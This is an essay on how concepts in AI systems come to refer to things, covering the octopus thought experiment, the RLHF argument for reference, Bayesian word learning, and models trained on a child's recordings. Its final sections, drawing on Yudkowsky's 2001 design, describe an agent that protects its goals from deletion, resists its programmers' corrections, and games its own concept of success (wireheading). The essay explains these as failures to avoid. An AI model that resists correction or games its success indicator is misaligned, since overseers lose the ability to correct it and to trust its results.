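A defender can limit which relations count, for example to real similarities and causal connections rather than artificial groupings. Another option is to let causes help determine what a concept refers to. If Ann is in front of the camera when the agent's "Ann" state becomes active, the rearranged interpretation looks wrong. Putnam answered that a theory about causes is only more sentences, which can also be reinterpreted. That seems to me to confuse a causal link with a statement about it, since a link between a fruit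 and a camera can fix reference without anyone having to state it.

### The octopus

Text-only language models test all three approaches because they receive no sensory data. *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that such a model cannot learn meaning, which it defines as a relation between the form of language and something outside it, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. In the paper's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies to one speaker in place of the other. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and nothing in the signals connects the word "coconut" to the fruit.

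Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to give itself away when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong, because language models answer such questions well. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with an octopus whose deception nobody ever discovers. Their version keeps the intuition that the octopus's messages have meaning only for the islanders.

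Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that meaning comes largely from *conceptual role*, the way an internal state relates to other internal states. For example, people use "unicorn" meaningfully although there are no unicorns. On this view, a model that learned only from text may still have meanings, depending on how its internal states relate to one another. This may well be right about meaning in a broad sense, but it doesn't answer Putnam's argument about reference.

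### How much structure text contains

Text-trained models recover a surprising amount of the world's structure. In one study that Coelho Mollo and Millière review, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of colour words paired with numerical colour codes. The model then produced good codes for words it had not seen paired with codes. In another study they review, researchers compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. They found that a linear mapping could convert one kind of representation into the other, and that the fit improved as the models grew.

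Researchers normally need some correct pairs of words and images to learn such a mapping. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried to learn one without any. Suppose a language model places "cat" at distance 1 from "dog" and 5 from "lorry", with "dog" and "lorry" 4 apart. If an image model has three unlabelled groups of pictures with nearly the same distances, only one of the six possible pairings fits. Ten categories have 3,628,800 possible pairings, so finding the best one is a hard search problem. Schnaus and colleagues developed a faster search method and tested many models on four datasets. In many cases they could match images to words from the distances alone, and they used no labelled pictures to build an image classifier that worked better than chance.

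This result weakens Newman's objection. His argument relies on our being free to invent the relation that makes a match, but here each model's distances were fixed before anyone compared them, so a good match is a discovery about the two models. However, if "cat" and "dog" were equally far from "lorry", two pairings would fit equally well. Even a perfect match connects words only to a model's representations of pictures, so something else has to connect the pictures to cats.

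The recovered structure also has gaps. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared how people and models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500. They covered features such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, how strongly people experience it through each sense, and how much it involves actions of the hand, mouth or other parts of the body.

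Agreement between the models and people was highest for features that involve neither the senses nor movement, lower for sensory features, and lowest for motor features. Models that were also trained on images matched people more closely on visual features. These models differ from the text-only ones in other ways, but a gain on visual features is what training on images should produce. The models are now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

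The study measured similarity to human ratings, but a concept can differ from the usual human one and still have the same referent. Someone born without a sense of smell will rate "rose" differently from most people, yet can still talk about roses.

### Words with a history

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use such cases to give a different answer to the octopus thought experiment. Many people have never met the mathematician Peano and know him only as the inventor of axioms that were really Dedekind's, yet they still refer to him when they say "Peano". On the view that Saul Kripke made popular, the name refers to Peano because a chain of uses leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a language model's training text also has such a history, since it consists of words that people had already used to refer to things. The model's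 words may therefore inherit their reference from that community.

The argument is strong for words, though it depends on whether producing a word in the usual way is enough to join the community of speakers or one must also intend to use it as others do. We can conclude less from it about concepts. When a model writes "ripe", the word may refer to ripeness because that is what "ripe" means in English, even if the internal direction that led the model to write it responds to redness. Similarly, if a person who confuses ripeness with redness calls a red but unripe fruit "ripe", the sentence is false because the word still refers to ripeness.

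### The argument from RLHF

Coelho Mollo and Millière want to show that the internal states themselves can refer. The final version of their paper, which appeared in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026, combines a causal theory with a selection-history theory. Its main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information.
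2. People's dealings with the world shape what they write, so a model trained on text has states that carry information about the world indirectly.
3. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token. Success at this depends on the text, so it does not in general give a state the function of tracking the world.
4. RLHF and similar methods reward a model partly for factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is.
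5. Such training therefore keeps states that help to produce accurate answers, and keeps them because of the information they carry.
6. Those states meet both conditions in the first premise, so they are about the world.

They allow exceptions to the third premise. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because tracking it is the best way to predict the moves. They make this second argument more cautiously and only for limited domains.

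The second premise is hard to deny. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts still refer to it, by way of teachers and books. The first premise is more open to dispute. Commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post about the paper, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a language model differs from a simple industrial controller, whose settings engineers also adjust until it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller has very simple content, since they do not claim that content requires understanding. One critic objected that RLHF is too small a part of training to give meaning to a model that would otherwise lack it. They replied that whether a model's states refer is a separate question from how impressive its answers are, and that a small amount of training can introduce a new standard of correctness.

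The weakest step is from the fourth premise to the fifth. In RLHF, the reward model's scores reflect people's choices, and the training algorithm never compares an answer with the world. Suppose that raters prefer the accurate answer in 90 out of 100 comparisons, and in the other 10 prefer an answer that repeats a popular mistake they share. A state that tracks the facts helps the model produce the preferred answer in 90 comparisons, but one that tracks what raters believe helps in all 100, so training favours tracking beliefs where the raters are mistaken.

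In RLHF, the rater's approval plays the role that food plays for the frog, because a false answer that the rater believes earns the same reward as a true one. A defender might reply that functions don't require perfect success, and that the frog's state can be about food even though frogs sometimes swallow pellets. But a fly feeds a frog and a pellet doesn't, whatever anyone believes about them, whereas the reward in RLHF depends on what the rater believes.

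Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise a similar question with an invented credit-scoring network. Its programmers train it on millions of old cases until its scores come close to those human assessors gave. It then gives an applicant, Lucie, a score of 550, and she asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Training corrected the network only for disagreeing with the assessors, so if they had underrated people like Lucie, copying their error would have counted as success. Cappelen and Dever answer that the output gets its meaning from its causal history, much as Kripke argued for names. This answer gives the score the right subject, but it doesn't show that training selected the network's states for tracking creditworthiness.

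So the argument succeeds to the extent that the ratings depended on the facts. It is stronger where raters looked up the answer than where they relied on their impressions. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit the claim to domains in which the tuning emphasized accuracy. The argument is stronger still when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, as when a computer runs the model's program to see whether it works, or when a robot learns from whether it managed to lift the cup.

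### The sensorigraph

In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that a camera or a body would not settle what a system's concepts refer to. A device called the *sensorigraph* records everything a person senses and every movement they make over a lifetime. Engineers train a network, the S-model, to predict the next moment of such recordings. Given a short stretch of someone's recording, the S-model can continue it with sights, sounds and movements that nobody could tell from a real recording.

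The S-model learns by predicting the next item in a recording that people made, just as a language model learns by predicting the next word that people wrote. Although the S-model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as one could want, neither model has interacted with the things recorded or written about. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but on this account that is a difference of degree.

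Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither multimodality (training on images or sound as well as text) nor embodiment is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. Neither is necessary if the RLHF argument works for a text-only model. As evidence that multimodality is not sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière cite CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. They doubt that this task gives CLIP's states any function beyond matching. For embodiment, they cite SayCan, which uses a language model to break a spoken request into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. By contrast, the robot model RT-2 learned to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve a goal, which could give its states new functions.

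The treatment of SayCan is convincing, but the treatment of CLIP fits badly with the argument from RLHF. Caption writers mostly described what was in the picture, so whether a caption matches depends on the world in much the same indirect way as whether a rater approves. If a rater's judgement can connect a chatbot's states to the world, it is hard to see why a caption writer's judgement cannot do the same for CLIP. If neither can, a text-only model needs some other source of reference.

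### Solving the problem or going around it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models do not solve the grounding problem but circumvent it by using content that people have already grounded. Floridi is the same philosopher who helped to formulate the Z condition. The paper compares two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On one, the person consults reliable human writing and interprets it. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets the output. For a person in situation *h*, the model's answer is sound if

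$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

which means that every claim the person takes from the model is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from the human sources. Any other claim is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. The reverse is also possible. If every gardening book said that ripe tomatoes are red, a model that repeated this would be sound by the definition and wrong about Emerald. When people in different situations might send the same prompt, the safe output contains only what holds for all of them. A grower of red tomatoes and a grower of Emerald may both ask "Is it ripe yet?", and advice to check whether the fruit has softened could suit both, while advice to wait for red would not.

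The diagram of the two routes also has an arrow from people to the world, which represents direct experience. The model has no such arrow, and Floridi and colleagues argue that this is why it has not solved the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the arrow is missing but deny that reference needs one. In their 2026 post they concede that the model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends entirely on other people's contact with the world. Harnad has objected that people can learn from descriptions of others' experiences only because they have enough direct experience of their own to ground the words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the right kind to ask about but thinks that only organisms achieve it.

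A chain of testimony leading back to a thing seems to be enough for a concept to refer to it, which is how people who have never seen uranium can still refer to it. Direct contact matters more for correcting mistakes. A person who reads that all ripe tomatoes are red can learn otherwise by biting into a ripe green one, while a model with only text has to wait until someone writes about it. Many current systems have cameras, tools or robot arms, so a lack of direct contact with the world is no longer a general objection to them.

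Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks both sides oversimplify reference as a line from one word to one thing. Nobody can inspect such a line in another person. People judge whether someone is referring to Paris by whether that person can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions, accept corrections, and return to the topic later. Rhee calls the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and uses a *referential profile*. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory, while a language model has only the traces that these profiles leave in text. Training turns those traces into numerical relations spread across the network, and the context then activates these relations. Rhee concludes that a model may have a derivative form of reference, but does not claim that it refers as people do.

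The account explains how a model can take the same word to mean one city in one sentence and another in the next, which a chain of past uses alone does not explain. It is less helpful for detecting shared mistakes. A community that had grown only red tomatoes would have a rich and consistent profile for "ripe" that included redness, and the profile alone would not show that including redness was a mistake.

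On any of these accounts, a concept could also refer to something people have no word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this possibility in their post, because models learn from unusual data and under unusual pressures. The tomato picker's concept, for example, might refer to some mixture of colour, gloss and height on the vine that predicted the teacher's answers slightly better than either redness or ripeness did.

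## Learning a concept from sensory examples by Bayesian inference

Suppose a child first hears the word "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could apply to Max, to Dalmatians, to dogs, to animals or to spotted things. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) asked how people settle on a meaning after a few such examples, often without being told what the word does not apply to. Their answer uses Bayes' theorem, as the greenhouse calculation did. The greenhouse agent took the meaning of "ripe" for granted and inferred whether one fruit was ripe. Here the learner infers the meaning itself, using each labelled object as evidence.

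### Hypotheses, priors and likelihoods

In this approach, a *hypothesis* is a set of objects that the word might apply to, and the *hypothesis space* contains all the sets that the learner considers. The *prior* P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis before any examples. It can favour "all dogs" over "all dogs except Labradors", for instance. The *likelihood* P(X | h) is the probability of getting the examples X if h is the right meaning. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the examples:

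$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The denominator sums over all the hypotheses, so the posteriors add up to 1. To judge whether the word applies to a new object, the learner adds up the posteriors of the hypotheses that include the object. It can therefore be fairly confident that the word applies to a poodle without having decided between "dogs" and "animals".

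### The size principle

Suppose a greenhouse holds 100 tomatoes, of which 20 are ripe. A teacher points to three of them, all ripe, and calls each one a "fep". The agent considers two meanings, "ripe tomato" and "any tomato", and assumes that the teacher picks at random from the things the word applies to. If "fep" means a ripe tomato, the teacher had a 1 in 20 chance of picking each one, so the probability of the three examples is (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. If it means any tomato, the probability is (1/100)³, or 1 in 1,000,000. The three examples are therefore 125 times as probable if "fep" means "ripe tomato" as they are if it means "any tomato".

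In general, if a hypothesis covers |h| objects and includes all *n* examples, its likelihood is (1/|h|)ⁿ. If it leaves out any example, its likelihood is zero. For two hypotheses that both fit the examples, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(X \mid h_1)}{P(X \mid h_2)} = \left(\frac{|h_2|}{|h_1|}\right)^{n}$$

Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*. Examples that fit both a smaller and a larger hypothesis favor the smaller one, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The formula assumes that the teacher can pick the same fruit more than once. If the three fruits have to be different, the ratio in the greenhouse example is about 142 instead of 125.

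The prior still matters. If the agent initially considers "any tomato" ten times as probable as "ripe tomato", the odds after one ripe example are 10 to 5, and the agent gives a 67% probability that an unripe tomato is also a fep. After three ripe examples, the odds are 10 to 125, and the probability falls to 7%.

None of the three examples contradicts "any tomato", so a learner that only crossed out contradicted hypotheses would learn nothing from the second and third. Counting how often the word occurs with each property would not help either, because every example was both ripe and a tomato. Under the size principle, the three ripe examples are evidence against "any tomato", because if the word applied to every tomato, three random examples would all be ripe only once in 125 times.

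But the same principle also favours the implausible hypothesis that "fep" applies to these three fruits and nothing else. Its likelihood is (1/3)³, which is about 296 times that of "ripe tomato". If the agent gave every possible set of tomatoes the same prior, this hypothesis would always be the most probable and the agent would never apply the word to anything new. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that a learner can generalize only if its prior gives most logically possible sets a zero or near-zero probability.

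### One example against three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested these predictions on 22 adults, using photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. Participants saw one or three examples of a new word from a puppet's language, then helped the puppet by picking out the other objects the word applied to from a set of 24. The three examples could be from one narrow kind (three Dalmatians), one everyday kind (three different dogs) or one broad category (a Dalmatian, a toucan and a pig).

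They also ran two experiments with children aged three and four, 36 in each, using toys instead of photographs. In the first, children who saw three examples also heard the word three times as often as children who saw one. In the second, the experimenter removed this difference by naming either a single toy three times or three toys once each, then asked about ten other toys one by one. The table gives the results for the adults and for the children in the second experiment, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

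| Examples of the new word | Adults: same everyday kind | Adults: same broad category only | Children: same everyday kind | Children: same broad category only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one narrow kind | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three of one everyday kind | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three from one broad category | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

After hearing a new word used for one Dalmatian, adults extended it to most other dogs. After hearing it used for three Dalmatians, they mostly kept it for Dalmatians, although the examples were also consistent with the word meaning "dogs". The children were more cautious after a single object, extending the word to only 40% of the other objects of the same everyday kind. After three objects of one narrow kind, they extended it to only 6%. The children heard the word equally often in both conditions, so they must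 have been sensitive to the number of different objects and not only to how often word and object occurred together.

To compare people with the theory, Xu and Tenenbaum built a hypothesis space from the adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. A clustering program turned these ratings into a tree of nested categories, and each category became a hypothesis. The model used the average dissimilarity of a category's members as a measure of its size, and gave a higher prior to categories that were clearly distinct from their neighbours. Its predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89. The correlation rose to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the prior of everyday categories such as "dog" by ten. The children's choices correlated at 0.91 without this factor and at 0.89 with it, so adults may have learned from experience that new words usually name everyday kinds.

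These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because Xu and Tenenbaum chose the factor of ten to fit the adults' data. They also asked the adults to rate similarity by whatever had mattered in the word task, so the hypothesis space came partly from the behaviour it was meant to explain. Comparisons with simpler models are better evidence. The model still generalized too broadly after three Dalmatians when it lacked the size principle. It could not reproduce people's graded uncertainty after one example if it used only the best hypothesis instead of a weighted sum.

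### How a teacher chooses examples

The ratio of 125 to 1 depends on the assumption that the teacher picks at random from the feps, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) call *strong sampling* in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks an object at random from everything available and then says whether the word applies. Each tomato has a 1 in 100 chance of being picked whatever "fep" means, so three ripe feps have the same likelihood under both hypotheses and the ratio is 1. The tomato picker's usual teacher, who answers "ripe" or "not ripe" about whichever fruit is in view, is closer to weak sampling. With this teacher, the useful evidence against "any tomato" is a fruit that the teacher calls "not ripe".

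An agent can become confident in the wrong meaning if it misjudges how its examples were chosen. Suppose a word means "ripe", and 4 of the 20 ripe tomatoes in a greenhouse are green Emeralds at the back. The teacher only points to fruit in the front row, where all the ripe fruit is red. If the agent assumes strong sampling, in which examples are drawn at random from everything the word covers, each red example favours "ripe and red", which covers only 16 fruits, over "ripe" by a factor of 20/16, or 1.25. Ten examples favour the narrower meaning by about 9 to 1, and twenty by about 87 to 1. Although every label is correct, the agent becomes steadily surer of the wrong meaning because it attributes the lack of green examples to the word's meaning rather than to where the teacher pointed.

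A good teacher does not pick at random at all. Under *pedagogical sampling*, the teacher chooses examples that will lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner takes this into account. Shafto and colleagues describe the two sides with a pair of equations, where *d* is the set of examples:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

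The number α measures how strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among correct examples. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. Because each equation depends on the other, they start from random examples and solve the two equations in turn until the answers stop changing.

In the greenhouse, with equal priors and a single ripe example, a learner who assumes the teacher picks examples at random favours "ripe tomato" over "any tomato" by 5 to 1. This learner would give "any tomato" a probability of 1/6 after a ripe example and 1 after an unripe one. A helpful teacher who means "any tomato" is therefore six times as likely to pick a given unripe tomato as a given ripe one. A learner who expects this favours "ripe tomato" by 25 to 1 after the same ripe example. Repeating the reasoning raises the ratio to 105, and it keeps growing with each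 round, because a teacher who meant any tomato would have pointed to an unripe one.

Shafto and colleagues tested the theory on 73 students with a game about rectangles. Some saw a rectangle on a board and chose points to help a learner locate it. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Others saw two points inside a hidden rectangle and had to draw the rectangle. When they believed a teacher had chosen the points, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. Students who had chosen the points themselves did not show this tendency.

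The second group was right to be careful, because two random points inside a rectangle are, on average, a third of its width and a third of its height apart. Anyone who mistook them for corners chosen by a teacher would draw a rectangle with about a ninth of the true area. The opposite mistake, treating a teacher's examples as random, wastes information. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught text patterns by giving strings that did or did not match them. Their examples came in clusters, which a learning algorithm could use but would miss if it treated each string as an independent draw.

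### Working out what a speaker means

Most speech that children hear isn't meant to teach them words. A parent may say "put the bear on the book" with a dozen toys in view, or talk about a grandmother who is somewhere else. Knowing what the parent was talking about would help the child learn the words, but the child would need to know some of the words to tell what the parent was talking about. *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning* (Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a model that infers what the speaker is talking about and what the words mean at the same time.

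Each hypothesis in the model is a *lexicon*, a list of links between words and kinds of object. The prior favours short lists. The likelihood comes from a simple account of speech in which the speaker intends to refer to some or none of the objects present, and each word either names one of the intended objects or does some other job, as "put" and "on" do. The model's input doesn't include the speaker's intention, so the model sums the probability of each utterance over every possible intention.

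Frank and colleagues tested the model on two ten-minute videos of mothers playing with their infants. They scored each lexicon by its *F score*, which combines the share of its links that are correct with the share of correct links that it found. Their model scored 0.55, while the best rival, a method from machine translation, scored 0.22. The new model did better mainly because it made fewer false links. Two thirds of its links were correct, against 15% of the rival's, because it could treat an utterance as not referring to any visible object. It still wrongly linked "on" and "put" to a ring. It also relied on a person's list of the objects visible during each utterance, which a robot would not have.

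The same calculation explains why children usually apply a new word to the object they have no name for. Suppose a child sees a toy bird and an unfamiliar object and hears "dax". Under the model's assumptions, if "dax" were another name for birds, speakers would use each name half the time. Ten earlier references to birds, all using "bird", would then be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times less probable than if birds had only one name. The model therefore links "dax" to the unfamiliar object without a built-in rule against synonyms.

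### What examples cannot show

Suppose all the ripe fruit in the greenhouse is red and all the red fruit is ripe. "Ripe" and "red" then cover the same 20 tomatoes, and the size principle gives a likelihood ratio of (20/20)ⁿ, which is 1 for any number of examples. Even after a thousand examples labelled "fep", the odds between the two meanings still equal the prior odds, as with Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts. A ripe Emerald labelled "fep" would rule out "red", because the fruit is ripe but not red.

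Bayesian inference can find the right meaning only if that meaning is in the hypothesis space. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Suppose "fep" means "ripe tomato", but the agent considers only "red tomato" and "any tomato", and is 99% sure of "red tomato". The teacher then points to a ripe Emerald, which is a green tomato, and says "fep". "Red tomato" drops to zero and "any tomato" rises to 100%, so a correct example has made the agent certain of something false. If the agent allows for mistakes by the teacher, it may instead keep "red tomato" and treat the Emerald as a mistake. An agent can build new hypotheses by combining old ones, but it still can't learn a meaning that it can't build.

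### Networks trained on a child's recordings

Xu and Tenenbaum built their hypothesis space from people's similarity ratings, and Frank and colleagues had a person identify the objects. Neural networks can learn from the images themselves. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on recordings from a camera that a child wore on his head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training data included 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances from 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours.

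One part of the model turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the utterance occurred together and less alike when they did not. The model contains no explicit hypotheses or priors, but in the ideal case this kind of training produces a score that rises with the ratio between the utterance's probability given that frame and its probability in general. That ratio is close to a likelihood ratio.

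Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four frames, one of which showed what the word named. Over 22 concepts, the model chose the correct frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on randomly shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so the learning depended on what the child saw and heard together. On pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, the model's accuracy fell to 34.7%. This test included rarer words, but the drop also suggests that much of what the model had learned about "spoon" or "button" was specific to one child's surroundings. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images with text from the web, scored 99.4% on the same pictures.

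Vong and colleagues also estimated that one direct label was worth at least seven examples from natural speech. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why. The study used CLIP to compare speech with what was in view in 325 hours of recordings from 19 children. Only about 13% of the utterances closely matched what was in view. CLIP missed some matches that people could recognize, so the true share may be higher, but most of what these children heard was clearly not a label for something in front of them.

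The original result has held up with other children. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used automatic transcription to train a separate model on data from each of the three children in the same collection of about 500 hours. On a new test with 41 concepts, the models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The child whose model scored lowest often heard his or her parents discussing things that were not in view. Training on about 3.5 times as much data from the first child helped only a little, with accuracy on the original 22 concepts reaching 63.2%.

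These models trained on shuffled recordings many times, up to 400 in the original study, whereas a child lives through each day once and in order. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore presented the first child's video as a single stream. The original method scored 27.5% this way, compared with 57.3% when they ran it on shuffled data. Their new method, which divides the stream into events of about three minutes and replays stored material alongside new material, scored 43.4%. However, its memory could hold up to 60% of the video, so the model could still see much of it more than once.

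*GAVAGAI* (Pal and Banerjee, 2026) addresses utterances that match nothing in view. During training, its method can assign a word either to a region of the image or to a "nothing" option, much as Frank and colleagues allowed a speaker to refer to none of the objects present. Adding this method to a model that learns by predicting captions raised accuracy on the child's recordings from 32.4% to 48.7%. A model trained to match frames with utterances, as in the original study, is still more accurate.

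### New words from a few labelled images

A network already trained to process images can learn a new word much faster. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (Kennington and Schlangen, 2025) reviews systems that train a small classifier for each word. If someone calls an object "the red box", the object becomes a positive example for both "red" and "box", while objects that nobody described with those words are negative examples. To find a red box, the system multiplies the two classifiers' probabilities for each object. One robot often learned a word from a single use of it and several camera frames of the object.

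*Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) examined how far this speed depends on the categories the network already has. The experiments used DINOv2, a vision network whose parameters stayed fixed, and invented words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal". A simple learner received five labelled images for each of three words. It averaged the network's activations over each word's images, then labelled a new image with the word whose average was closest. Some words stood for one ordinary category, such as frogs. Others joined two categories that the network placed close together, at a middle distance or far apart.

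| What the word stood for | Accuracy (guessing gives about 33%) |
|---|---|
| One category | 94.3% |
| Two categories close together | 84.7% |
| Two at a middle distance | 65.4% |
| Two far apart | 53.0% |

Vera describes the last result as approaching chance, but it is well above 33%. A learner that stored the individual images instead of averaging them did no better on any row, so averaging alone does not explain the decline. Vera also tested 100 pairs of categories to separate closeness in the network from closeness in meaning. Accuracy was about 88% for pairs close in the network and 82% for pairs far apart in it, whether or not their meanings were related.

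The fixed network thus acts much like a prior, making some meanings easy to learn from five images and others hard. More examples may overcome that difficulty, but they cannot restore a distinction that the network has discarded. If the network turns ripe and unripe Emeralds into the same list of numbers, a learner that receives only those numbers cannot tell them apart, however many labels the teacher provides.

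## Treating a concept's content as a hypothesis about an external standard

An agent that is certain "ripe" means "red" can't learn otherwise from a teacher who calls a green tomato ripe, because it will assume the teacher is mistaken. This certainty is more dangerous when the concept defines the agent's goal, because the agent will act on its error and may also resist correction. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposes a remedy called *external reference semantics*, in which the agent treats its description of the goal as a set of probable hypotheses about something outside itself, and what its programmers tell it as evidence about that thing.

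The book describes a design for a future AI. It calls the external standard *Friendliness*, which roughly means benefiting people and not harming them. The programmers teach the AI.

### Three ways to state a goal

An agent gives up a means more easily than an end. If the tomato picker waters the plants only because it expects more ripe fruit, it will stop when it learns that watering doesn't help. But an agent that treats its top-level goals as correct by definition has a reason to protect them. Suppose it has three such goals and a programmer tries to delete one. If the agent allows this, its future self will pursue only the other two. Because the agent judges that outcome by its current goals, it will conclude that preventing the deletion is better, even if it has no survival instinct.

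Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways in which an agent might conceive its goal. For the tomato picker, they would be:

- **By concept:** "Pick whatever my concept 'ripe' contains."
- **By description:** "Pick fruit that is red and soft."
- **By external referent:** "Pick fruit that is actually ripe, which is probably fruit that is red and soft."

An agent whose goal is defined by one of its own concepts can satisfy that goal by changing the concept. If an agent seeking ripe fruit changes "ripe" to cover every fruit within reach, it satisfies its goal completely without finding any more fruit that is actually ripe. This is a form of *wireheading*, in which an agent satisfies an indicator of success instead of succeeding.

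A fixed description removes that temptation, because editing the concept would not produce more red, soft fruit. But it also gives the agent a reason to resist its programmers. If they try to add "or green, if the plant is an Emerald", the agent predicts that its future self will spend time on green fruit, which has no value under the current description.

Having the concept refer to an external standard avoids both problems. The agent can't make tomatoes ripe by editing its concept of ripeness, and the programmers' correction gives it useful information about which tomatoes are ripe.

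An agent can store only a representation of ripeness, not ripeness itself. Yudkowsky replies that the same is true of every concept. An agent can change its stored belief about the sky from "blue" to "green", but its camera will still show a blue sky, and the failed prediction will expose the error. Treating the sky as external means keeping the belief open to this kind of correction. This describes how the agent should behave, but it does not settle which property "ripe" refers to, which the theories of content were meant to explain. Correction is also difficult in practice for a concept like Friendliness, because at first the agent can check its belief only against the programmers' statements.

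### The 100,000 possible worlds

Suppose an agent gives a plan, X, a 90% chance of being Friendly. A programmer may call the plan Friendly, call it unFriendly, or say nothing. Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 possible worlds and divides them as follows:

| | Programmer says "X is Friendly" | Programmer says "X is unFriendly" | Programmer says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
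| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

If the programmer says "X is Friendly", only the 72,100 worlds in that column remain possible. X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, so the probability that X is Friendly rises from 90% to 99.86%. If the programmer says "X is unFriendly", 9,009 worlds remain. X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, so the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 99.90%. If the programmer says nothing, 18,891 worlds remain, and the probability that X is Friendly rises to 95.24%. Silence counts as mild approval because this programmer comments on 91% of unFriendly plans but only 80% of Friendly ones.

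The odds form shows where these large changes come from:

- **"X is Friendly":** The programmer says this about 80% of Friendly plans and 1% of unFriendly ones, a likelihood ratio of 80. The odds that X is Friendly rise from 9 to 1 to 720 to 1.
- **"X is unFriendly":** The programmer says this about 90% of unFriendly plans and 0.01% of Friendly ones, a ratio of 9,000. The odds that X is unFriendly rise from 1 to 9 to 1,000 to 1.
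- **Silence:** This follows 19.99% of Friendly plans and 9% of unFriendly ones, a ratio of about 2.2. The odds that X is Friendly rise to about 20 to 1.

Most of the strength of this evidence comes from the rarity of false statements, or in Yudkowsky's words, "how much you wouldn't expect to hear it if it weren't true". If the programmer objected to only 45% of unFriendly plans instead of 90%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 4,500, but an objection would still raise the probability that X is unFriendly to 99.8%. If, keeping the 90% rate, the programmer wrongly objected to one Friendly plan in 100 instead of one in 10,000, the ratio would fall to 90 and the probability would reach only 91%. With wrong objections to one Friendly plan in ten, it would reach 50%.

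He admitted that he had made up the numbers, and a human teacher would find it hard to keep the false alarm rate down to one in 10,000. The greenhouse teacher calls 20% of unripe fruit "ripe", so that answer has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, not 80.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to ask

The agent's description of Friendliness may be wrong. Suppose a future has a 90% chance of matching the description, and the description has a 90% chance of being correct. Yudkowsky multiplies the two and gives that future an 81% chance of meeting the external standard. This assumes that the two chances are independent. Even then, 81% is a minimum, because the future could meet the standard by luck if the description is wrong.

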